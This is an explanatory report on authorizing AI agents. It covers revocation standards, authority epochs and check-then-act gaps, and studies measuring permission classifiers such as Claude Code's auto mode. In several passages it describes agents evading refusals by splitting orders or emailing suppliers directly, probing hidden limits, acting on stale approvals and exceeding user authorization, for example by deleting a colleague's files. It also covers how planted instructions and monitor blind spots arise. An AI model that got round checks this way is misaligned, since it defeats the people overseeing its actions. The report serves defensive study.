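The idea of re-checking access during use is older than AI agents. Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu described it in *The UCON-ABC Usage Control Model* (2004), when publishers were looking for ways to control films and documents after customers had received them. Earlier access control systems mostly made one decision before access began. Under UCON (usage control), the system keeps checking whether to allow access while it is in use, and can end it partway through.

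The decision depends on authorizations, obligations and conditions. Authorizations are rules about the attributes of the user and the thing used. Obligations are things the user must do, such as keeping an advertisement open while using a free service. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day. The system can check each one before use or throughout it.

UCON's attributes can also change because of the use itself. Park and Sandhu give the example of a service that admits ten users at a time. When an eleventh arrives, the system ends the session of whoever started earliest or has been idle longest. That user's access is no longer justified, even though the user did nothing wrong and nobody edited the rules.

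The purchasing agent fits this model well. Its remaining budget is a changeable attribute, because each order reduces it. The company could make writing to a log an ongoing obligation, and end the agent's access if it stops writing. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats UCON as a foundation for continuous authorization of agents and claims no novelty for dynamic authorization itself. UCON specifies what the system should decide and when, but not how information about a change reaches the component that decides. Expiry, signals and per-request decisions serve that purpose.

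Zero trust brought the same thinking to whole company networks. Rose and colleagues distinguish a decision point that judges each request alone from one that considers the requester's recent history. Judging each request alone is faster, but it can miss an attacker who stays within the stolen account's normal rights. A decision point that uses history might detect that an agent which usually buys two keyboards a month has just ordered forty. This requires the company to keep a record of normal behaviour, and an agent that picks a new plan for every goal may not have much of a normal pattern.

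### The standards in late 2026

OAuth 2.0 remains the basis for most of this. Its successor, OAuth 2.1, was still a draft in February 2026, although the Model Context Protocol already followed it, according to Booth and colleagues. NIST's August post points to two extensions that matter for agents. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it, but it doesn't stop the rightful holder from using a stale permission. Rich Authorization Requests let a token carry a detailed grant, such as payments of up to $1,000 to one supplier, whereas an ordinary scope might permit payments in general.

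NIST has also finished general guidance on tokens, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid drafted for government agencies and cloud providers in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*. NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September 2026. According to Jadhav (2026) in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, it covers issuing, verifying and revoking tokens for single logins, logins shared between organizations and access by programs.

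The main standard for revocation signals is the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). It defines messages for events such as an ended session, a changed credential or a device that no longer meets company rules. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit standards body, approved it as a final specification in September 2025, along with the framework that delivers the messages. A CAEP message reports a change, and the receiving service decides how to respond. CAEP has no message specifically for a lowered spending limit, so the sender would have to report it as a change to a token's contents.

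AuthZEN, from the same foundation, covers per-request decisions. Its Authorization API, a final specification since early 2026, sets the format for the enforcement point's request, which describes the requester, action, resource and context, and for the decision point's yes-or-no answer. A company can then replace its decision point without rebuilding every gateway. The company still chooses the rules and data behind each decision.

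Transaction Tokens are still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, and NIST's August post describes them as work in progress. When a request enters a company's systems, a server issues a very short-lived token that records who started the request and why. The token travels with the request from one internal service to the next, so that authority can shrink along the way but not grow.

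NIST's concept paper of February 2026 was meant to show how such pieces fit together for agents. Booth and colleagues asked whether policies can update when an agent's context changes, for example when it gains a new tool, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. They proposed to build a working example at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), NIST's applied security laboratory, and to limit it at first to agents inside companies, leaving out agents from untrusted sources. Their list of candidate standards includes one for creating and removing identities across many systems and another for access rules that can change in response to events, but it omits CAEP, AuthZEN and Transaction Tokens. The August post adds AuthZEN and Transaction Tokens but still doesn't mention CAEP, which is odd given how many of the filings asked for fast revocation.

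The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second post in the series that began in August. The centre has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, according to NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses in place of AI). A draft project description is still to come, so the working example and the practice guide based on it are some way off.

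Other groups have also produced many proposals. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, distinguishes several, including two independent proposals called AAuth. Dick Hardt's AAuth now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation, while the version by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth. An IETF working group is developing another scheme, the AI Identity Management System. A company that builds on any of these today may have to rebuild later, but short-lived OAuth tokens and a decision point in front of payments are available now and should remain useful whichever proposal is adopted.

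### Sub-agents, queued jobs and what "revoke" covers

The arithmetic above assumes one agent with one token. Suppose the purchasing agent creates one sub-agent for desks and another for chairs, each with its own token, and queues a job to pay the supplier at three o'clock. If finance revokes the purchasing agent's token at noon, the sub-agents keep working with their own tokens and the payment job still runs at three.

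API Evangelist (2026), a blog about the interfaces between programs, relays the idea that authority forms a graph, which runs from a login session through refresh and access tokens to delegated credentials, jobs and their effects. An instruction to revoke an agent could cover one token, one run, every sub-agent, every running job or everything the run created. Unless someone has specified which, the revocation can work as designed while the incident continues through a branch of the graph that nobody recorded.

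Delegation increases both how many stale actions are possible and how long they can continue. Ten sub-agents working at the same rate as a single agent take ten times as many stale actions, so a five-minute token allows 150 on average instead of 15. If each agent can issue a full-length token to a sub-agent just before its own expires, a chain of three with 60-minute tokens can keep acting for up to three hours after the permission stopped being justified.

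Forbidding any token from outlasting the token it came from is a simple fix for the stretching. The multiplication is harder to fix. The authorization server can keep a register of every token derived from a grant and revoke them together, but only if it issued all of them. The register will not include a sub-agent at another company or one that uses a copied API key. Alternatively, each service can verify the whole chain of delegation on every request, so that revoking the first delegation disables all the later ones. The service then needs current information about every delegation in the chain, and other organizations may hold some of it. AARC's guidance on token lifetimes excludes multi-step delegation from its scope and suggests that other methods may better suit the risks of such delegation.

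Queued jobs are hard to control because they can take effect long after they are approved. Shajari describes a trading order that is approved and then waits in a queue while new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit. A worker program that treats everything in the queue as approved will carry out the order anyway. Revoking the agent's token may not help, since the worker probably uses its own, and only a check just before the order takes effect would stop it.

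Revoking everything at once can leave work half done. If the company has paid for the desks and finance's revocation also cancels the job that books the delivery, the desks stay in the warehouse. The principal has to decide in advance which unfinished jobs should stop and which should run to a safe end. Revocation also can't undo what has already happened. As API Evangelist puts it, "you cannot cryptographically un-send an email", so the company has to cancel, compensate or clean up.

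### What a refusal does to the agent's plan

When the ordering system refuses the $3,000 desk order, the agent usually carries on, because the refusal enters its prompt like any other tool output.

Windley (2026), in *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI*, argues that this is an advantage. Windley treats a plan as a tentative list of steps, each of which the agent proposes to an enforcement point. A refusal narrows the remaining options, leads the agent to ask a person, or directs it to an acceptable alternative. For example, the agent might look for desks that cost less than $1,000 in total, or ask the office manager whether the order can wait. Frequent checks are then less disruptive, because a refused step need not end the task.

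Windley also wants the decision to depend on purpose. In this view, an employee's role gives them standing authority because they are trusted to use judgment, but an agent should have only delegated authority, which is tied to the reason for the action and ends when that reason no longer applies. The same agent might be allowed to read a contract to renew it but not to summarize it for a competitor. However, if the agent supplies the purpose, a confused or manipulated agent can supply one that passes. The principal could instead record the purpose at the start, but the decision point would still have to judge whether a particular step serves it.

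The feedback can also lead the agent to work around the rule. After the refusal, it might split the purchase into three orders of $1,000, or bypass the ordering system by emailing the supplier directly. Windley argues from how agent loops work and doesn't measure how often agents respond as intended. One reason for doubt is that agents pursuing broad goals can unpredictably "seek, probe, and execute multiple paths", according to NIST's August post. In the AISI tests, the agents that wrongly thought their task couldn't be solved within its scope behaved similarly.

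Whether a refusal is safe therefore depends largely on what else the agent can try. If the $1,000 limit applies to each order, the agent can get around it by splitting the purchase. If the decision point adds up all orders and reserves money for each, the first of the three uses up the allowance and the other two fail. The email to the supplier still works unless the supplier accepts orders only from the ordering system. In general, a rule about a result, such as money leaving the account, is harder to get around than a rule about one way of reaching it.

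Refusals also reveal information. An agent that can submit trial orders could find an unknown limit between zero and $5,000 to the nearest dollar in 13 attempts by halving the range each time, which takes about two minutes at six attempts a minute. This does no harm if the limit is a budget, and the company might as well state it in the refusal. But an agent that found the amount at which a fraud detector starts to flag payments would know how much it can move unnoticed, so a refusal without details is better there.

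The company can also count refusals. An agent that finds a cheaper desk after one refusal is doing its job, but one that submits five variations of the same refused order within a minute should lose its access until someone has looked at what it is trying to do.

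## Tying authority to current evidence and checking again before an action takes effect

A run of refused orders gives the company new information about its agent but doesn't change the agent's spending limit. The decision point compares each order with the $5,000 limit recorded in the finance system. Suppose finance chose that figure after a trial in March, in which the agent made two mistakes in 400 simulated purchases. If the provider replaces the model in June, the trial is a poor guide to how the agent will behave, but every new check will still apply the $5,000 limit.

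Shajari proposes Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, in which a system records which evidence justifies an agent's authority and recalculates that authority when the evidence stops applying.

### From evidence to authority

The principal first declares an authority ceiling, the most it will ever let the agent do. The agent's effective authority is what it may do at a given moment, which can be lower than the ceiling but never higher.

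A piece of evidence, such as a test result, counts only if it is valid, meaning genuine and unexpired, and applicable, meaning that current conditions match those it depends on. Such evidence can support claims, for example that the agent chooses suppliers reliably. The principal's policy then determines how much authority those claims justify.

In symbols, let A be the ceiling, X_t the state of the agent and its surroundings at time t, E_t all the evidence on file, and P the policy. The usable evidence is

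E*_t = { e in E_t : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X_t) }.

This evidence supports a set of claims C_t, and the effective authority is

A_eff(t) = F(A, X_t, E*_t, C_t, P), with A_eff(t) ⪯ A.

The sign ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect". It is used instead of an ordinary "less than or equal to" because authority covers several things, such as suppliers, spending and human approval, so two permissions can't always be ranked. For example, permission to spend $1,000 at any of ten suppliers is neither more nor less permissive than permission to spend $5,000 at one of them. X_t also enters the formula directly because some rules apply regardless of the evidence about the agent. If an exchange halts trading, a trading agent may not place orders, however well it did in tests.

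The formula lists what may affect authority and caps the result. The difficult part is deciding how many good test purchases justify how many dollars, and Shajari leaves that to the rules for each field of work and to each principal's policy.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) is a close precedent for the ceiling. It also sets a fixed ceiling, and it treats separately whether an old grant survives a change in the agent or its task, so a grant can lapse even for actions far below the ceiling. Shajari acknowledges this precedent and says the combined route from evidence through claims and policy to authority is new.

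### How a true result stops applying

Suppose the March trial used version 1 of the model and prices that moved by no more than 5% a week. In July, a shortage doubles the price of monitors. The trial result is still valid, since the agent did handle 398 of 400 purchases correctly and nobody has tampered with the record. But it no longer applies, because the agent never had to decide in the trial whether to buy at double the usual price or wait. Finance therefore lacks evidence for trusting the agent with $5,000 in this market, though the agent has not necessarily become worse at its job.

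In Shajari's trading example, an evidence item called E-17 supports claims about an agent's model and strategy. It assumes that the agent runs model version M1 and that two conditions outside the agent hold: the market is in a normal or elevated state, and market data is at most 30 seconds old. If any of these assumptions fails, E-17 no longer counts as evidence.

Whether a trial result is invalid or only inapplicable affects what the company must do next. When monitor prices settle, the March trial applies again, and the agent can regain its authority without another test. The company must replace a forged or expired result. If the model changes, the company needs a new trial unless the old one explicitly covers the new version.

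The same reasoning applies to agents that rewrite their own memory or learn new skills while they work. Such an agent keeps its name and credentials and may well become more capable, but its earlier trial took place before these changes. Under Shajari's rules, greater capability alone never increases an agent's authority. The policy can also restrict only some actions, so that the agent can keep searching catalogues while a person approves its payments.

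### The authority epoch

Recalculating authority doesn't withdraw approvals that the decision point has already issued. To invalidate them, Shajari uses an authority epoch, a version number that increases by one each time effective authority rises or falls, and only then. The decision point records the current epoch in each approval it issues, and the enforcement point rejects any approval whose epoch is no longer current.

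In the earlier desk order, the agent's limit is $5,000 under epoch 41. The decision point approves the $3,000 purchase and records epoch 41 in the approval, and the payment waits for the supplier to confirm its stock. At noon prices jump, the March trial no longer applies, the policy cuts the limit to $1,000, and the epoch becomes 42. At three o'clock the payment program presents its approval, and the enforcement point rejects it because the approval is from epoch 41. The agent may apply again, but the order now exceeds its limit. The epoch would also have advanced if finance had cut the limit by hand, so the method also covers Workflow Authorization Drift.

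The enforcement point only has to compare two whole numbers, without checking furniture prices or rerunning the policy. The drawback is that a new epoch invalidates every earlier approval, even for orders the new limit allows. If the agent also had an $800 chair order waiting under epoch 41, the enforcement point would reject it too, and the agent would have to apply again. If prices recovered and the limit returned to $5,000, the epoch would become 43, and the old desk approval would still fail.

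Shajari's prototype uses one epoch for everything an agent may do, so anyone who can repeatedly make the evidence look bad can keep canceling all the agent's pending work. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack. Separate epochs for separate tasks would limit the damage. A company could also require a second source before acting on doubtful evidence, but that would delay its response when the evidence is right.

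### Four questions about one payment

A system that checks one thing about an approval can appear to have checked everything. Shajari separates four questions, and the answer to any one of them can be "no" even when the answers to the other three are "yes".

| Question | A case where the answer is no | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this request allowed? | The desks cost $6,000 and the limit is $5,000 | The decision point |
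| Is the authority behind the approval current? | The approval carries epoch 41 and the epoch is now 42 | The authority epoch |
| Is the basis of this particular approval current? | A manager withdraws consent to the desk order | A separate version number for the basis |
| Is the effect protected against a last-moment change? | The epoch changes between the comparison and the payment | One indivisible step |

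When the manager withdraws consent to the desks, the agent's general $5,000 limit doesn't change, so the epoch stays at 41 and the old approval would still pass. Shajari therefore adds an optional authorization-basis version, which advances when something that individual approvals depend on changes. The prototype does not implement it.

None of these version numbers shows whether an approval covers what the agent is about to do. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 published security flaws, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained in effect after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script after a person had approved it. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. One installation dialog, for example, showed the user a command but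 hid its arguments. Checking that approvals were still current would have missed most of these flaws, though 13 of the 17 were in OpenClaw, so the proportions may not hold for other products. The remedy is to tie each approval to the exact action. Shajari describes doing this with a digital fingerprint of the order's details, though the prototype lacks that too.

A checker can also combine parts of different approvals. Suppose a manager approved the desks at the supplier's first quote, and that approval is still in force. The supplier then issued a second quote, which the manager approved and later rejected. A careless checker looks for an approval in force and finds the first, then looks for an approval of the current quote and finds the second, even though no approval in force covers the current quote. Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorization, prevents this by requiring one complete,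 current justification for the exact action when it takes effect. This error appears only in constructed cases, not in any of the 17 flaws.

### When the comparison and the payment are separate steps

Suppose the payment program reads the current epoch and finds 41, which matches. Twenty milliseconds later the epoch changes to 42, and thirty milliseconds after that the payment goes out. The company has now paid $3,000 under a $1,000 limit, even though every component followed its instructions.

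Checking later narrows this gap between check and use but does not close it. To close it, the comparison and the payment have to form one indivisible step, as with reserving part of a budget. Here, that step is a database transaction during which the epoch cannot change.

Santos-Grueiro tested this with an approval service and a separate service that carried out the approved changes. Rechecking both services just before acting caught approvals withdrawn before the recheck, but let through all 15 requests whose approval was withdrawn after it. The remedy was a reservation, a short-lived permit for one exact action. The second service used up the reservation in the same step as making the change, and none of the unauthorized changes went through. The experimenters set the timing deliberately, so the result shows that the flaw exists but not how often it occurs. Checking, reserving and writing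 together typically took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, a negligible delay for a purchase such as desks.

An approval can go stale even if the limit stays the same, because other agents may use up the same budget. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, sent 256 simultaneous transfers against a budget that could cover only 50. When checking and spending were separate steps, about 80 went through. Their own system, MasuGate, which protects the budget from the check until the transfer is complete, allowed exactly 50.

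Peng and Wu also ran 256 scripted purchasing jobs, with no language model involved, through MasuGate and two existing tools for governing agents. On average, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit let through about 72 purchases, of which 59 were valid. Omnigent let through about 108, of which 66 were valid, and MasuGate let through about 71, all valid. Ordinary error rates would be lower, because Peng and Wu steered half the jobs toward scarce budgets and stock to provoke conflicts. Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit, which it checked and charged in one step. Its errors involved team budgets and stock, which the test setup checked before the purchase and updated afterwards. This difference within the same tool is good evidence that checking and updating in one indivisible step prevents such errors.

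Human approval lengthens the time between the check and the purchase, and other purchases can use up the budget while the manager is deciding. Rechecking the budget after the manager approves is safe but can waste the manager's time. In one of Peng and Wu's tests, competing transfers invalidated every pending approval. Reserving the money when the request went to the manager kept all the approvals valid, and the system refused the competing transfers immediately. However, if the manager takes a week to decide, the money is unavailable for other purchases during that time.

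These methods work best when the company controls both the check and the system where the action takes effect. A bank will not let a customer's database lock its payment system, and it has no access to the customer's epochs. Shajari accepts that a check just before the call to the bank leaves a small gap unless the bank takes part. A reservation leaves a gap too, because Santos-Grueiro's permits remain usable until they expire, even if someone withdraws the original approval. A ten-second permit allows about ten seconds of stale authority.

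If the bank's reply is lost, the company can't tell whether the bank has paid. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) allows a second attempt only after the provider certifies that the first had no effect and can no longer have one. A small prototype blocked 44 attacks and allowed 44 matching legitimate requests.

Notifying agents when an approval or condition changes is clearly worthwhile, but the service still has to make the final check because a change can come after the last notice. Santos-Grueiro instructed five models to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then altered one of these partway through the task. Without notice of the alteration, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task through an unauthorized action in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30, though in many of these runs the model had no way to find out. Timely notice reduced the figures to one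 and zero, respectively. When the models instead had a tool for looking up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always used it and made two unauthorized completions, while Sonnet 5.5 used it in a third of its runs and made 22.

### Tests of the trading prototype

Shajari built a prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading program, with a simulated broker. The evaluation covers six scenarios.

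| What happened | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent ordered permitted shares, then options, then a product missing from its list | The share order reached the broker; the other two did not |
| A new model replaced the tested one | The agent's authority shrank |
| The market left the tested conditions and later returned | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent lost live trading; both recovered, and the epoch went from 1 to 2 to 3 |
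| Two policies faced the same change and the same evidence | The cautious one allowed $1,000 and no live trading; the tolerant one allowed $5,000 and live trading |
| Someone changed the dashboard's colour theme | Authority and epoch stayed the same |
| An approval from epoch 1 arrived during epoch 2 | The gateway rejected it without calling the broker |

All 93 automated tests passed. Of these, 48 cover the trading scenarios, 25 cover the core program, and 20 belong to an early version for security operations, which Shajari doesn't count as evidence.

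These are regression tests, which show that a program behaves as its author specified. Shajari designed the framework, wrote the program and chose the test scenarios, so the results can't show how often the system would make the right decision in practice. The tests cover one field and use a broker that is part of the experiment. The test of the old approval presented it after the epoch had changed, so it confirms that the gateway compares the numbers correctly, but not that it would catch a change at the last moment.

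The most important missing test is a comparison with a well-made alternative. A competent engineer could write a rule that cuts the limit to $1,000 whenever the market leaves its usual range, and combine it with short-lived approvals and a version check before each trade. In the market scenario, that system could produce the same result without any record of evidence and claims. Shajari's design would have to earn its extra complexity by missing fewer changes or needing less upkeep. Shajari says that such a comparison has yet to be made. (Shajari also has two patent applications pending in this area.)

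### Noticing the change and judging the evidence

An epoch advances only after a component detects a change and recalculates the agent's authority. If the company's price feed fails at nine and the shortage begins at noon, the epoch stays at 41 and the desk payment passes, even though the check is indivisible. Checking at the point of payment removes only the delay after a change is detected.

Someone must also have recorded what each piece of evidence assumes. If the record of the March trial doesn't mention stable prices, the system will ignore a doubling of prices, just as it ignored the new colour theme, because no recorded evidence depends on it. An observer couldn't tell from the system's behaviour whether a change was harmless or an assumption was missing from the record. The theme scenario shows that the prototype ignores changes that affect no recorded assumption, but it doesn't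 show that the recorded assumptions are complete.

Shu's *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar limit in another commit-time check. The check allowed all 700 legitimate cases in an outside test suite and correctly handled the kinds of change it was built to represent. However, it also permitted invalid actions in 25% of the suite's attacks, because those attacks broke rules that it did not represent.

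Evidence can also be valid and applicable but still misleading. Whoever chose the 400 purchases may have left out the difficult ones. An agent that can tell a trial from real work may behave better in the trial, and Shajari concedes that the formal model does not cover this. Neither requirement establishes that the source is trustworthy. An attacker who controls the price monitor could make it report stable prices throughout the shortage.

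A company might ask an AI model to assess such evidence, since a model can read far more trial records and logs than a person can. Shajari allows for this but treats the model's assessment as one more piece of evidence, and notes that the company may then also need evidence about how reliable that model is.

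## How well people, rules and AI models make the decision at each check

When the purchasing agent submits an order, a person, a fixed rule or an AI model may decide whether to allow it. A manager knows things that aren't in any record, such as that the office seats only twelve people, but may not read the request closely. A rule checks only the fields its author chose, such as the supplier and the price. A model can compare the whole request with what the office manager originally asked for, if the system gives it both.

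Rules, models and people also differ in speed. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules about agents and reports that evaluating a rule took less than three milliseconds. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model typically took 3.3 seconds to judge a shell command, a text instruction to a computer's operating system. If a manager needs five seconds per request, checking a thousand requests would take about three seconds with a rule, 55 minutes with a model and 83 minutes with the manager.

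A checker's miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it allows, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. Both rates are needed to judge a checker, because one that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Most measurements come from programming agents, and the largest set concerns Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally required the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (early 2026). The company described approval fatigue, the habit of clicking without reading, which NIST also warns about. By August, users were accepting 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

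A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users' settings are better evidence of how much care they take. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

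In another experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew that the study was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An AI classifier, a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block", stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

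The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the fall, but it can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Reducing the number of prompts would probably help, though on this evidence it wouldn't make people good at reading shell commands.

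The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. An engineer whose own database was at risk would presumably check more carefully. The commands were also obviously dangerous from their wording, which favors a model that judges text, and Anthropic, which sells the product, published no false-alarm rates from the experiment. For routine prompts, the difference between 14% and 89% is large enough to matter even if these limitations explain much of it, but it is a poor guide to how a manager would handle a single $3,000 payment.

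The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. But users choose between manual approval and the classifier. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to manual checking whenever a session touches the production systems that customers rely on. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because they involve more dangerous work.

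### How Claude Code's classifier works

The classifier is part of a setting called auto mode. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in this mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Many actions never reach the classifier. Agents can read and search files without its approval because doing so changes nothing. They can also edit files inside the project, because developers can normally review and reverse those edits with version control. Users can exempt specific commands, but auto mode sets aside any exemption broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the creation of sub-agents.

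For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the output of tools, where an attacker might have planted instructions, and a separate program scans that output before the agent reads it. But without that output, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. By August, the company had given the classifier some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private location.

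The model decides in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again in the second stage, reasoning step by step before deciding. In the company's first tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions allowed rose from 6.6% to 17%, because the second stage allowed some that the first had flagged.

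When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the decision. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decisions back to a person, or stops the agent if nobody is there. Auto mode blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user requests them.

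### Why one classifier can miss 17% or 81%

Anthropic based its first figures for the classifier on its own employees' use of Claude Code. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but the miss rate of 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions. The classifier missed about nine of these, so sampling error alone could put the true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

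In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of the system. They wrote 128 tasks in software operations, such as cleaning up old files, in which the user's aim is clear but the limits are not. Among 253 actions that changed something, the system allowed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorization.

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what they counted. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to project files, which the classifier never receives. Ji and colleagues included these because a user cares whether the whole system stops a harmful action. On the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, its miss rate was 70.3% and its false-alarm rate was 31.9%. The file edits therefore account for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two studies, and most of the rest presumably comes from the tasks. Ji and colleagues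 attribute the gap to a different workload and see no contradiction with Anthropic's figure.

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), explains why such tasks are so hard. It tested newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks, and their checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers, without saying whose files. The checker approves the agent's proposal to delete a colleague's files, although the answer key allows deleting only the user's own.

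Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was not in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. A checker therefore had no way to look the rule up, though it could have been more cautious or asked the user. Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to this user and this project. Miss rates on those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False alarm rates also fell, from 10–42% to 2–3%.

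Stronger models didn't help in the same way. With the original requests, a stronger model didn't improve the results in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses appeared to fall from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 acceptable actions rose from 23 to 134.

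Anthropic's own review of the classifier's misses points to the same weakness. In most of them, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

The scope statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions seldom are. Some misses remained even with the scope stated. Codex rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorized and medium risk, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. For the purchasing agent, this would be like approving a chair from an unlisted supplier because it is cheap.

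The 17% figure is for dangerous actions that arose in real work and that somebody noticed. The 81% figure is for overreach after vague instructions, including actions the classifier was never meant to judge. The testing company Apollo Research also built synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. A company that wants to use a similar model to check purchases would have to test it on purchases, with requests as vague as the ones its staff actually write.

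### Commands that look the same and do different things

A clear scope doesn't help if the checker can't tell what an action will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, whose instructions are different, it deletes the source code.

They tested checkers on 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a safe twin in which the same request and command ran a harmless tool. A model that read the whole conversation but couldn't observe the command's effects blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Claude Code's auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier, blocked few commands of either kind, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when there was no checker.

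Wu and colleagues propose running each command first in an isolated copy of the workspace. Their system, Caper, records what changed and gives the model a short report. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, the system restores the earlier state. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and only 1.0% of their safe twins. When it replaced the classifier in Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Seeing the actual effects allowed the model to approve commands with confidence. Asking it to predict the effects instead reduced harm just as well but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

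The method raised the cost per task slightly, from 1.7 to 1.9 cents, and added only about half a second to each approved command. The method works only where the system can undo the trial, which rules out payments and emails. The closest equivalent for the purchasing agent would be a preview from the ordering system that shows the total charge, every item and the delivery address before the order becomes final.

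Showing a model more can also backfire. Yang and colleagues found that tool outputs did not reduce misses overall when the scope was vague, but cut them from 9% to 2% when it was clear, because a command to cancel a job by number doesn't identify the job's owner. Anthropic withholds these same outputs to protect against planted instructions. Yang and colleagues included no planted text in what the checkers read, so they measured the benefit of the outputs but not this risk. A short factual report like Caper's is a reasonable compromise, although it too can contain text that an attacker wrote.

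### Fixed rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules about the tool's name and arguments. The purchasing agent's list might allow orders only if the supplier is on the approved list, the category is equipment and the price is at most $1,800. The system looks first for a rule that forbids the call, then for one that allows it, and blocks the call if it finds neither. It always gives the same answer to the same call under the same rules, whatever the agent has read.

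Since nobody wants to write a new list for every task, a language model drafts one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If the agent finds out that the user's name on Slack is "alice", for example, the new list can restrict messages to that one recipient. The danger is that a planted instruction could persuade the model to loosen the rules. Progent guards against this with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a list P allows. A new list P′ takes effect automatically only if

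A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old list didn't. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In AgentDojo, the task set that Lilienthal and Hong also used, only 6% of the changes were expansions.

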